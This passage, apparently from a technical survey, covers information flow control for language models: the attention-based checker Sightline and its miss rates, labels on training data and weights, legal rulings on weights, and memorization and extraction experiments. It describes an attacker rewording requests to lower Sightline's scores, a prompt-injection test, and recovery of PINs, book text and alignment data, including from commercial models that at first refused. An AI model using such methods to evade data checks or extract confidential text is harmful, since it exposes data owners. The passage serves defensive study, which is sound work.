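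This situation is common. In one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave less than 1 percent of the probability to other tokens. Among the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked a used input above an unused one in 63 to 75 percent of comparisons, compared with 91 to 96 percent for Sightline. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of GIF for this test and judged it by whether the output visibly used an input, which is not what GIF estimates. Still, the failure on confident outputs follows from GIF's formula.

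### What attention can and cannot show

Sightline relies on attention, the operation by which a language model passes information from one position in a text to another. At each layer, a position t forms several weighted averages, called heads, of information from itself and earlier positions. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1. In a standard transformer, the usual design of language models, all other operations handle each position separately, so a change at an earlier position s can reach t within a layer only through a head.

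Xu and colleagues proved, also in Lean, that the effect of a small change at s on a head's output at t, per unit of change, is at most

a_ts · c_ts,

where a_ts is the attention weight and c_ts depends on the head's other numbers. If no chain of attention weights leads from B to the output, a small change in B has no first-order effect on it. This bound works in the safe direction, like the join rule. By itself it excludes almost nothing, because a model normally gives every part of its input at least a little attention.

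A very small weight doesn't prove that an input was irrelevant either, because a document's text helps determine how much attention the document gets. Suppose a head attends to B only if B mentions a merger, in which case the assistant writes about the merger. If B doesn't mention one, the head gives B almost no weight, but an answer without the merger still reveals that B doesn't mention it. In Xu and colleagues' numerical example, the weight on an input is 0.000000002 for one value and nearly 1 for another, and the output changes with it. They compare this to the implicit flow through a branch that never ran, as in Fenton's program.

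They found no such case in their data. For every one of 11,746 inputs that Qwen3-8B used, at least 11 heads had an attention weight of 0.01 or more. Ordinary prompts may rarely produce the problem, but an attacker could try to create it.

A large attention weight is also inconclusive, because a later step can discard or cancel the information a head collected. Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that the output used an input. It processes the prompt and the finished output in a single pass. For each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, it records the average and highest attention from the output to the input, and the input's share of all attention to the prompt. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns these 3,456 numbers into a score. The pass takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and an open model can run it on a closed model's prompt and output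 with little loss of accuracy.

The training examples came from three language models that judged whether each output visibly reflected an input. Copying, rewording and decisions based on the input all counted. This standard is weaker than noninterference. The random lists in the PIN experiment do not visibly use the PIN, so even a perfect version of Sightline would drop the PIN's label from them.

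### Choosing a miss rate

No threshold on the score can separate all used inputs from all unused ones, so Xu and colleagues set the threshold to allow a chosen rate of misses. A miss is a used input whose label Sightline drops.

They take one used input from each of n groups of repositories and sort the scores. For a miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, with

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 groups and α = 1 percent, k is 10, so Sightline drops an input's label if its score is below the tenth lowest. If a new input that was used comes from the same kind of source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10/1,001, just under 1 percent. This argument, known as conformal prediction, works for any scoring method. A poor scoring method has the same limit on the miss rate but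 removes fewer unnecessary labels.

At a miss rate of 1 percent, the methods removed the following percentages of labels from inputs that the output had not used:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| Best other method for that model | 29.4 | 22.4 | 37.7 | 26.8 |
| Removing one input at a time | 14.1 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
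| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

GIF does badly here because it gives many important inputs a score near zero when the model is confident. If the threshold is low enough to miss only 1 percent of used inputs, almost no unused inputs fall below it. Sightline did less well on Nemotron, which has attention in only 4 of its 42 layers and passes information between positions mostly by another mechanism. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold on one collection of programs and tested it on another, Sightline still removed 43.8 to 60.1 percent. The programs were real, but their original data was not available, so language models filled in plausible input values.

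### What a one percent miss rate means for confidential data

If 870 of 1,000 inputs affect the output and the 1 percent miss rate applies evenly, Sightline wrongly drops about 9 labels. It rightly drops between 57 and 85, depending on the model. Between 9 and 13 percent of the dropped labels would therefore be wrong, because unused inputs are rare. A company that looks only at the miss rate could underestimate this percentage.

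Misses also accumulate. If the output of a longer task depends on 20 confidential inputs and each miss is independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If misses are independent, a task with 100 inputs has a 63 percent chance of at least one miss. Real misses are probably not independent. Xu and colleagues note that inputs from the same prompt template tend to be missed together, which would make tasks with at least one miss rarer but increase the number of misses in each.

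The miss rate is also an average over all kinds of prompts. With a threshold set to miss 5 percent on Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1 percent in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrected this but removed fewer labels. Prompts can always be divided in other ways, though, and a method that misses 1 percent of flows on average could still miss every flow in a type of prompt that makes up 1 percent of the sample.

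An attacker would look for that type. The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration sample as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool, but an employee who wants to get B past the label check can choose the wording of every request. If the employee has a copy of the scoring model, they can try many wordings in private and use only those with a low score. In a test of Sightline, a rule against untrusted data blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out injected instructions. But the instructions came from AgentDojo, whose attacks are designed to mislead agents rather than to lower Sightline's scores, and the test concerned untrusted rather than confidential data.

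The harm from a miss depends on which text the system releases. If it releases the original output, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, a miss can send text based on B to Bob. If the system used Sightline's scores only to choose which documents to leave out, and the model then answered again without them, a miss would make the new answer worse but would not put B's text into it. The choice of documents could still leak up to log₂ k bits. This approach would also replace Siddiqui and colleagues' search over many labels with two passes, one for the scores and one for the new answer, but neither team has tested it.

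## Training and the label of the weights

The labeling rules for answers and summaries assume that the model's weights are public. If a company trains the model on A and B, both documents can affect every later answer, even when neither is in the model's input. To label such a model, the company first has to know what data it used for training.

### How labels reach a training job

Lineage is a record of which data produced which other data. Meta (2025) describes how it collects lineage for a model that ranks matches in Facebook Dating. The training job's configuration file names a table, a feature computed from users' religion, and the resulting model, so software can link the table and the feature to the model. Meta also records data flows while jobs run, using the data-loading code and the training framework. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic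 Analysis* (Jha and Aydin) describes a lineage graph with billions of links.

For its web systems, Meta compares samples of the values that enter and leave a program. If "Buddhist" goes in and comes out, Meta has high confidence in the link. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, the comparison finds no match, just as a text filter can miss a paraphrase, and a developer has to decide whether the data flowed.

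Lineage shows where data went but doesn't block anything. Meta blocks data flows with Policy Zones, which it describes as information flow control for purposes (Meta, 2024). The labels in Policy Zones determine what data may be used for, while the labels on A and B list who may read it. In Meta's example, "banana data" may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not into banana bread. When labeled data is about to flow to an unlabeled destination, engineers can label the destination, block the flow, or reclassify the flow if the output doesn't really contain the data.

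Purposes combine the same way readers do. If one table is for spam filtering and billing and another is for spam filtering and research, a job that uses both may serve only spam filtering.

Meta (2025) tracks data about messages, such as delivery times, through its data warehouse under the label MESSAGING_DATA. A parser works out which tables each database query reads and writes. A separate service then checks that the restrictions on the output are at least as strict as those on the inputs. It signs a token, which the warehouse's permission service examines before granting access. The system analyzes tens of millions of flows a day.

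Training jobs read and write data through functions that call the same service. A job that reads a labeled table takes on the table's label, and everything the job writes, including temporary tables and the finished model, gets the job's label. Engineers can override this label, for example through the model's declared business purpose. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes an additional check for data from the company's AI glasses. A training job starts only if all its datasets are permitted for the job's purpose.

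### Where Meta's tracking ends

Policy Zones treats a training job as a single step. Meta compares this to checking a database query instead of every row the query touches. The label therefore belongs to the model as a whole, and the weights don't record which part of them came from which table. Meta's lineage system logs which version of a model responded to a request, so an engineer can look up the datasets behind a response, but that list is the same for every response from the same version.

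Mistakes earlier in the pipeline can also make the model's label wrong. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a column called "age", which might hold a person's age or how long a cache keeps an entry. Fixed rules classify about 85 percent of such items, and a language model classifies the rest. If the classifier misses personal data, every later step, including training, handles that data without the protection it should have.

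The parser can't analyze programs in the warehouse that aren't database queries. Meta still keeps the data for some of these programs in separate stores, the older method that Policy Zones was supposed to replace. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three approaches from early versions of Policy Zones that Meta had to redesign, including one that passed labels automatically from service to service.

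Meta also ran into label creep, because any incidental use of restricted data restricts everything derived from it. Reclassification stops this spread. Depending on the label, its grounds can include expert review or a method such as differential privacy.

A purpose label can let a spam filter trained on message data run for every user, including those who are not allowed to read the data. This is permitted because spam filtering is one of the label's allowed purposes. A label that lists permitted readers would require declassification first.

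### One training step

Training changes the weights θ in many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss L, which is high when the model predicts the examples badly. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; batch).

The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The new weights depend on the old weights and on the batch, so their label is the join of both. With sets of permitted readers, that is

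ℓ(θ′) = ℓ(θ) ∩ ℓ(batch).

A model with a single weight shows what happens over several steps. Suppose each document is a number d that the weight should approach, and the loss is ½(θ − d)². The gradient is then θ − d. Let A, B and P be the numbers a, b and p, and let η be 0.1:

| Training so far | Weight | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | everyone |
| A | 0.1a | {Alice, Bob} |
| A, B | 0.09a + 0.1b | {Alice} |
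| A, B, P | 0.081a + 0.09b + 0.1p | {Alice} |

The last step uses only a public document, but it starts from a weight that already depends on A and B, so the label stays at {Alice}.

To remove A exactly, the company would have to return to the weights from before A and repeat everything that came later. Logging the steps and subtracting the one that A caused would not be enough, because A also changed the starting point for the steps on B and P. A's step added 0.1a, and subtracting that from the final weight leaves −0.019a. In a real model, the later gradients depend on the earlier weights in much more complicated ways.

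A's share of the weight shrinks as training continues on other documents. After 100 more steps, the coefficient of a would be about 0.000002. The label doesn't reflect this change because it records only whether A had any influence. But in a real model, the influence of some training text doesn't fade at this steady rate, and extraction experiments have recovered some passages word for word.

Training choices can also carry information. If an engineer stops training when the model performs well on dataset B, the number of steps depends on B, even if B was never in a batch. This implicit flow gives the weights B's label.

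A model fine-tuned on A and B is therefore for Alice alone. If the company adds a document that only Bob and Carol may read, the set of permitted readers is empty. Large collections make this likely, for the same reason that summaries of many sources have few readers. With 10,000 documents and an independent 99.9 percent chance of access to each, an employee's chance of access to all of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

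so a company of 1,000 people would probably have no one who could use the model. The company may still train such a model, but it can't show anyone the output.

### Labels on individual weights

Even if a system gives each of a real model's billions of weights its own label, ordinary training on A soon leaves none of them public. The first step changes nearly every weight. Any weight that stays the same acquires A's label in the next step, because its gradient depends on the other weights.

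The main exception is the table that holds a row of numbers for each input token. If training uses the simplest form of gradient descent and the model doesn't use the same table to produce its output, a token's row changes only when the token occurs in the training text. Suppose "Falcon" is a single token and occurs only in B. Its row then keeps its original public value unless the model is trained on B.

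A row that training leaves unchanged looks like a public weight, but it shows that its token was absent from the private text, just as the missing assignment in Fenton's program revealed the secret. Anyone who has the original model can compare the two tables and list the tokens that occurred in the training documents. To be safe, the system would have to raise the label of every row, whether or not the row changed.

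Accurate labels on individual weights would also help Bob little. A standard model uses weights from every layer to compute each answer, so the answer takes the join of their labels. To serve Bob, the system would have to leave out every weight that depends on B, which is nearly all of them after ordinary training. Separate labels become useful only if, from the start, the training method keeps the documents' influences separate. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a modular design that does this.

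### Choosing a label for the whole model

The simplest policy labels the model with the join of the labels on all its training data, so only people who may read all of that data can use the model. This policy requires no experiments and no assumptions about what an attacker can do. It works well when the data has one audience, such as when a team trains a coding assistant on its own repository.

For a whole company, the same policy means either very few users or very little training data. Tiwari and colleagues describe this problem for a coding assistant. Training it on every repository may let employees learn about code they aren't allowed to open, but training it only on repositories that everyone can read makes it worse. In their test on text from 50 Reddit forums, fine-tuning consistently improved how well the small model GPT-2 predicted the text.

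The company could also train a separate model for each combination of security domains. With m domains there are up to 2ᵐ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 domains. The company would need fewer models than that, since it needs them only for combinations that some person or group has. But it would still have to train a new model whenever someone's permissions changed to a combination it had no model for, and promptly withdraw that person's access to the old model.

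A company can instead make the model more widely available and treat this as declassification, as Wutschitz and colleagues do with the release of a model trained on all the data. An advantage is that someone is then responsible for the decision. The company can weigh the benefit of a better assistant against the sensitivity of the documents and leave out the most sensitive ones before training.

Someone who declassifies a summary can read it first, but nobody can review a model's weights in this way, because they are billions of numbers and the model's possible answers are too many to inspect. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, the owner of every restricted document would also have to agree to the declassification. The company can't recall copies of the weights after releasing them. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and provides only answers, it can at least shut the model down when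 it discovers a leak.

The remaining option is to replace the label with a measured quantity, such as the share of training passages that an attack can recover. A measurement can distinguish a model that barely depends on B from one that reproduces it verbatim, whereas the join gives both the same label. But a low recovery rate means only that particular attacks failed on most documents. If a model reproduces one document in 10,000, the rate is 0.01 percent, but that document has still leaked in full.

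Differential privacy gives a bound that holds against every attack, if its assumptions fit the data. In either case, someone has to decide what number is low enough for Bob to use the model. The measurement is evidence for this declassification decision, and the label stays in force until someone makes that decision.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

If the system could find the training documents behind a particular answer, it could join only their labels. Wutschitz and colleagues define what it would have to find. A source of an answer is any subset D′ of the documents for which

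f(x, D′, U) = f(x, D, U),

so that a system built from D′ alone would give the same answers with the same probabilities. The full collection is always a source, and there may be several smaller ones. Because f includes training, checking a candidate subset means training a new model. Practical methods search for matching text or estimate the effect of retraining.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the complete training data of the institute's open models, several trillion tokens, for passages from a model's answer. Within a few seconds, it displays documents that contain the same wording. Its developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and an answer that paraphrases a confidential document may not match its wording.

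Influence functions estimate an effect instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* explains the idea: *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) starts from the question of how a prediction would change without one training example, which would usually take too much computation to answer by retraining. The method therefore estimates what would happen if the example z counted very slightly more in training. For a question and answer q, the resulting change in the loss, per unit of extra weight on z, is

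−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Both gradients are taken at the final weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula's value is large when training on z pushes the weights in a direction that matters for q. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations.

These estimates do find training examples that affect a model's output. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test with false facts in the training data, such as text in which "Canada" replaces "Italy". It removes the ten examples that a method ranks highest for each entity, then retrains the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations on the pretraining data of large models didn't check whether the highest-ranked documents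 had the relevant property. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question.

A ranking of documents by influence can be good enough to find the main cause of an error and still be unsafe as a basis for labels, because a label has to cover every document that influenced the answer, including those with small effects. Thousands of documents may each score close to zero and together determine the answer.

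If A and B share information, both can get low scores, as in the removal test for inputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) discusses this problem for items in a model's input, where detecting influence that several items have only together requires testing them in combination. For training documents, each such test would require another training run.

Text that the model has memorized can also receive a low score. If the finished model gives each correct token of a passage in B a probability of 0.9999, the loss on that passage is almost zero, and so is its gradient ∇L(z). The factor H⁻¹ can compensate for this in theory, but approximations often add a constant to H to keep the calculation stable, which limits this compensation and can leave the score small.

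A system also can't safely act on a low score. It can drop a document from the model's input and run the model again, but it can't do this with a training document, because the only answer available comes from weights that depend on B. Tracing is more useful after a suspected leak, when an investigator is deciding which documents to examine first.

### Personal data in weights

Regulators and courts have had to decide how to classify weights without a theory of labels. Data protection law applies to personal data, so a developer may want to show that a trained model is anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and asked regulators to judge each case.

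Under the opinion, the likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support its claim with records of how it selected and cleaned the data and with the results of simulated attacks.

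This is a measured quantity with a legal threshold. Unlike noninterference, it allows a small probability of disclosure and covers only information about people. A model that revealed the plans for Project Titan but no personal data could count as anonymous.

### Whether weights contain works

Two courts reached different conclusions within a week in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because Stability AI had copied Getty's pictures to train it. In its judgment, published by The National Archives, the court accepted that something intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, can be an infringing copy. But it held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never did.

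According to expert evidence in the case, one dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1. The weights could not have stored the whole dataset, but the difference in size doesn't rule out that they stored a few images. The experts agreed that a network can learn general patterns and memorize individual examples at the same time, and they named duplicates in the training data as the presumed main cause of memorization.

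The court didn't have to decide the legal effect of memorization, because Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its works. The judge accepted that training on the pictures had altered the weights, and rejected only the claim that this made the weights a copy. In information flow control, the alteration is enough to give the weights the pictures' label.

Getty's appeal concerns that claim. The High Court ruled on permission to appeal in December 2025 (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to argue that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal will hear the case in 2026.

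The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The regional court held that the weights contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the copies in ChatGPT's answers.

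The same court extended this reasoning to music in 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of the original. The Freelance says the ruling directly contradicts the Getty judgment. The two courts describe weights very differently, but they also had different evidence, since GEMA could show its members' works coming out of the models and Getty had conceded the point.

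Neither approach determines who may use a model trained on B. Copyright protects a text's wording, but a company may need to protect a single fact in it. The Munich rulings come closer to a label on weights, because they attach consequences to the model itself before anyone queries it. But they do so only for works that someone can extract from the model.

### Classified data

US classification rules contain something close to a join. Executive Order 13526 (2009) requires people who create a document from classified sources to carry over the sources' markings. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest one. Applied to training, these rules would mark a model trained on secret and top-secret text as top secret.

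The order can also require a higher label than the join of the training data's labels. A compilation of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. Weights trained on thousands of unclassified military reports might meet that condition, although the order was written before modern language models and doesn't mention weights.

Governments have published little about models trained on classified text, but more is known about systems that avoid such training. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, where the model could read classified files without being trained on them. The weights therefore don't depend on the agencies' files, though the documents and answers still need the usual controls.

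## What memorization and extraction experiments show

Experiments can partly show how much of document B is left in the weights of a model trained on it. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights store the data in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces the stored text in its output. A model may have memorized a text that nobody manages to extract. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that extracted text must have been memorized, because a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt can only have come from the weights.

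### Four tests

In the most common test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, prompt the model with the first 50, and compare its continuation with the other 50. In greedy extraction, the model always picks the most likely next token, and extraction succeeds if the continuation matches exactly.

Assistants usually pick tokens partly at random, so probabilistic extraction calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact text. If p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on, then

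p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀.

Anyone with the weights can compute p, the probability that the model generates a passage verbatim, in one pass without generating text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.001. That is a high bar for 50 tokens, since the model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.87.

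Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations that are almost the same as the original, here with at most five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. There are too many to check, so the method searches for the most likely ones and reports a lower bound on the total.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a Meta model from 2023, the three tests give very different results:

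| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Failure, because the likeliest continuation differs slightly from the book |
| Probabilistic | 14.3% chance of the exact text per attempt |
| Near-verbatim | At least 71.6% chance per attempt |

Someone who tries 20 times gets the exact text at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.143)²⁰ ≈ 95%.

The fourth test, membership inference, checks only whether a document was in the training data. The tester might compare how well the model predicts the document with how well a model trained on other data does. Suppose Bob has an unsigned draft of a merger agreement and wants to know whether the same text is in the company's files. If a model trained on those files predicts the draft unusually well, he can infer that the text is there without extracting any of it from the model.

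### How much the choice of test matters

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues cut *The Great Gatsby* into 13,390 overlapping passages and tested Llama 2 70B on all of them. They also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of passages that counted as extractable.

| Text and model | Greedy, exact | Probabilistic, exact | Probabilistic, near-verbatim |
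|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B | 7.24 | 20.91 | 32.3 |
| Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B | 0.61 | 1.61 | 2.57 |

A company that ran only the greedy test would miss about three quarters of what the near-verbatim test finds. Many of the differences between the near-verbatim matches and the original text are trivial. One passage had no chance of appearing exactly as in the book, but appeared with probability 0.78 if a space after a dash was ignored. The results differ even more between the two texts. *The Great Gatsby* is famous and exists in many editions, and a typical Wikipedia article has fewer copies.

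### Comparing with text the model never saw

A match between a model's output and its training text is evidence of memorization only if the model would be unlikely to produce the same text without training on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prompts that ask a model to repeat a sentence. The model succeeds equally often on training text and on new text, so its success is not evidence that the sentence is stored in its weights.

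They therefore run each test on similar text from after the end of training as well. For OLMo 2 32B, they used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from later articles:

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate that the later articles could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could be due to ordinary predictability. Almost none of the 50-token matches could, and the only one found among the later articles was text that existed before training ended. Most researchers therefore require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

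To measure memorization of a single book, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compare it with a newer book by the same author. They count a passage as memorized if its probability is higher than that of every passage in the newer book, excluding quotations of older text. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book is likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ still counts as memorized, but it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. *Killer Instinct*, another book in the same training data, had only one passage above its threshold.

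More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* is therefore in the weights, but someone who can only ask for continuations has no practical way to extract it. This offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and already knows most of a confidential sentence. If only a salary is missing, the attacker can insert every plausible figure and see which version the model assigns the highest probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered PINs by a similar comparison.

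### How many bits a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that producing a text doesn't prove memorization, since a model can solve an addition problem it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a comparison with unseen text resolves this objection. Morris and colleagues eliminated the problem by training models on random tokens, which can't be predicted from general patterns.

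Suppose each training sequence has 64 tokens and each token is a random choice from 2,048. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives sequence x the probability p(x), a compression program that uses the model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to encode x. The saving must come from what the model stored about x during training:

stored bits = 704 − (−log₂ p(x)).

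A model that encodes a 704-bit sequence in 100 bits has stored the other 604 bits. As the number of training sequences grows, the total number of bits stored rises until the model is full, then levels off. Morris and colleagues found this limit at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

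At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold

1.5 × 10⁹ × 3.6 / 8 = 675 million bytes,

or 675 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in their list of capacities had about 7 million parameters. A novel is roughly half a megabyte of plain text, so the space would be enough for over a thousand novels even without compression.

Models trained on ordinary text also memorize until they reach their capacity. When the training data exceeds that capacity, they memorize less of each example and rely more on general patterns. A model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the model divided this capacity evenly, a document of 1,000 tokens would get 2 bits. But the division need not be even, as the example of *The Da Vinci Code* shows.

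But when a company fine-tunes the same model on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the model has about 2,900 bits of capacity per token, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. Pretraining has already used much of that capacity, but even a small remainder would be enough to store every document in full.

### Adapters

Companies often train an adapter instead of changing the whole model. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the model and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each matrix it adapts. If the frozen matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, the two narrow matrices have r(d₁ + d₂) trainable weights in total, where the rank r is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 1, that is 2,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

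*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters memorize, using random sequences like those described above. On a small test model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. Adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters with about the same number of weights on the attention layers.

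On the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 weights memorized 2.53 bits per weight, or about 174 kilobytes in total, and was still improving slowly. A random nine-digit identity number takes 30 bits, so by this count the adapter has room for about 46,000 of them. An adapter that a company shares to give a model its house style could also contain a large part of the company's client list.

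How much of this capacity a model uses depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the given answers, the model had stored 92 percent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits of eight-digit ones. An eight-digit secret has 26.6 bits, so about 10.6 bits remain unknown. If all the secrets were stored equally well, an attacker would have to consider about 1,600 candidates instead of 100 million.

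Training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none of the secrets in the model. The model tries out its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can learn a secret only after guessing it. GRPO could therefore protect confidential details that occur only in the answers, but not necessarily those in the questions.

### Data from later training stages

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the data that developers use after the first training stage to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They gave open models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote questions and answers. Many of these were nearly the same as training examples, and the models reproduced some questions from reinforcement learning word for word. For some of those questions, the probability that the model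 would generate the question rose from 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ afterward. This is compatible with the GRPO result, because the model is given the question during reinforcement learning but not the answer.

The result again depends on how the texts are compared. One output that repeated a multiple-choice problem from the training data with different wrong options had a similarity of 0.70 by counting edits and 0.99 by comparing embeddings. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string comparison finds less than a tenth of what embedding comparison counts as revealed. They set the embedding threshold by manual judgement, and a model that has learned only a type of problem may also write one very similar to a problem in the training data. For confidential records, embedding comparison can count too many outputs as matches, because two invoices that differ only in the amount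 have almost identical embeddings.

This attack needs no knowledge of the training text, whereas the prefix tests assume that the attacker already has half of the passage. But it requires control over the input format, which providers of closed models normally don't allow. Such output can also be used to train another model, which makes it relevant to distillation.

### Repetition, size and rare strings

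*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites earlier research that found extraction increases with model size and with the number of copies of a text in the training data. For example, near-verbatim extraction from *The Great Gatsby* succeeded for 240 passages with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 535 with the 13-billion version and 4,324 with the 70-billion version, so ten times as many parameters gave 18 times as many passages. A company that tests a small model and then deploys a larger one trained on the same documents can't assume the result will hold.

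Barbero and colleagues found that a model was more likely to memorize an example if similar examples occurred in earlier training stages or if the same problem appeared in several versions. Business documents contain a lot of this repetition, since replies quote earlier emails and a contract may exist in a dozen drafts. A program that removes only exact duplicates will keep all of those drafts.

Rare strings that follow no pattern can also be memorized. The planted secrets were random digits, and supervised fine-tuning stored most of their bits. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that leakage of personal data in fine-tuning depends on how often the data occurs, the task, the language and model size. Audits that use poorly chosen planted secrets can miss leaks that better ones would reveal.

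### Books from commercial models

Providers of commercial models try to prevent the models from reproducing training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well this worked on four models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorized. They gave each model only a few words from the beginning of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models complied from the start, and two refused at first.

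To avoid counting coincidences, the study counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with one run per model, were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
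| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of three other books, two of them in the public domain.

In most of the experiments, however, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 percent of the book or less. The first step failed with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, and for a novel from July 2025 included as a control. GPT-4.1 reproduced no block of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, although it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 percent of that book, or about 3,700 words.

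GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. The later chapters could still be in its weights, since Ahmed and colleagues found that starting from other chapters could reveal more memorized text.

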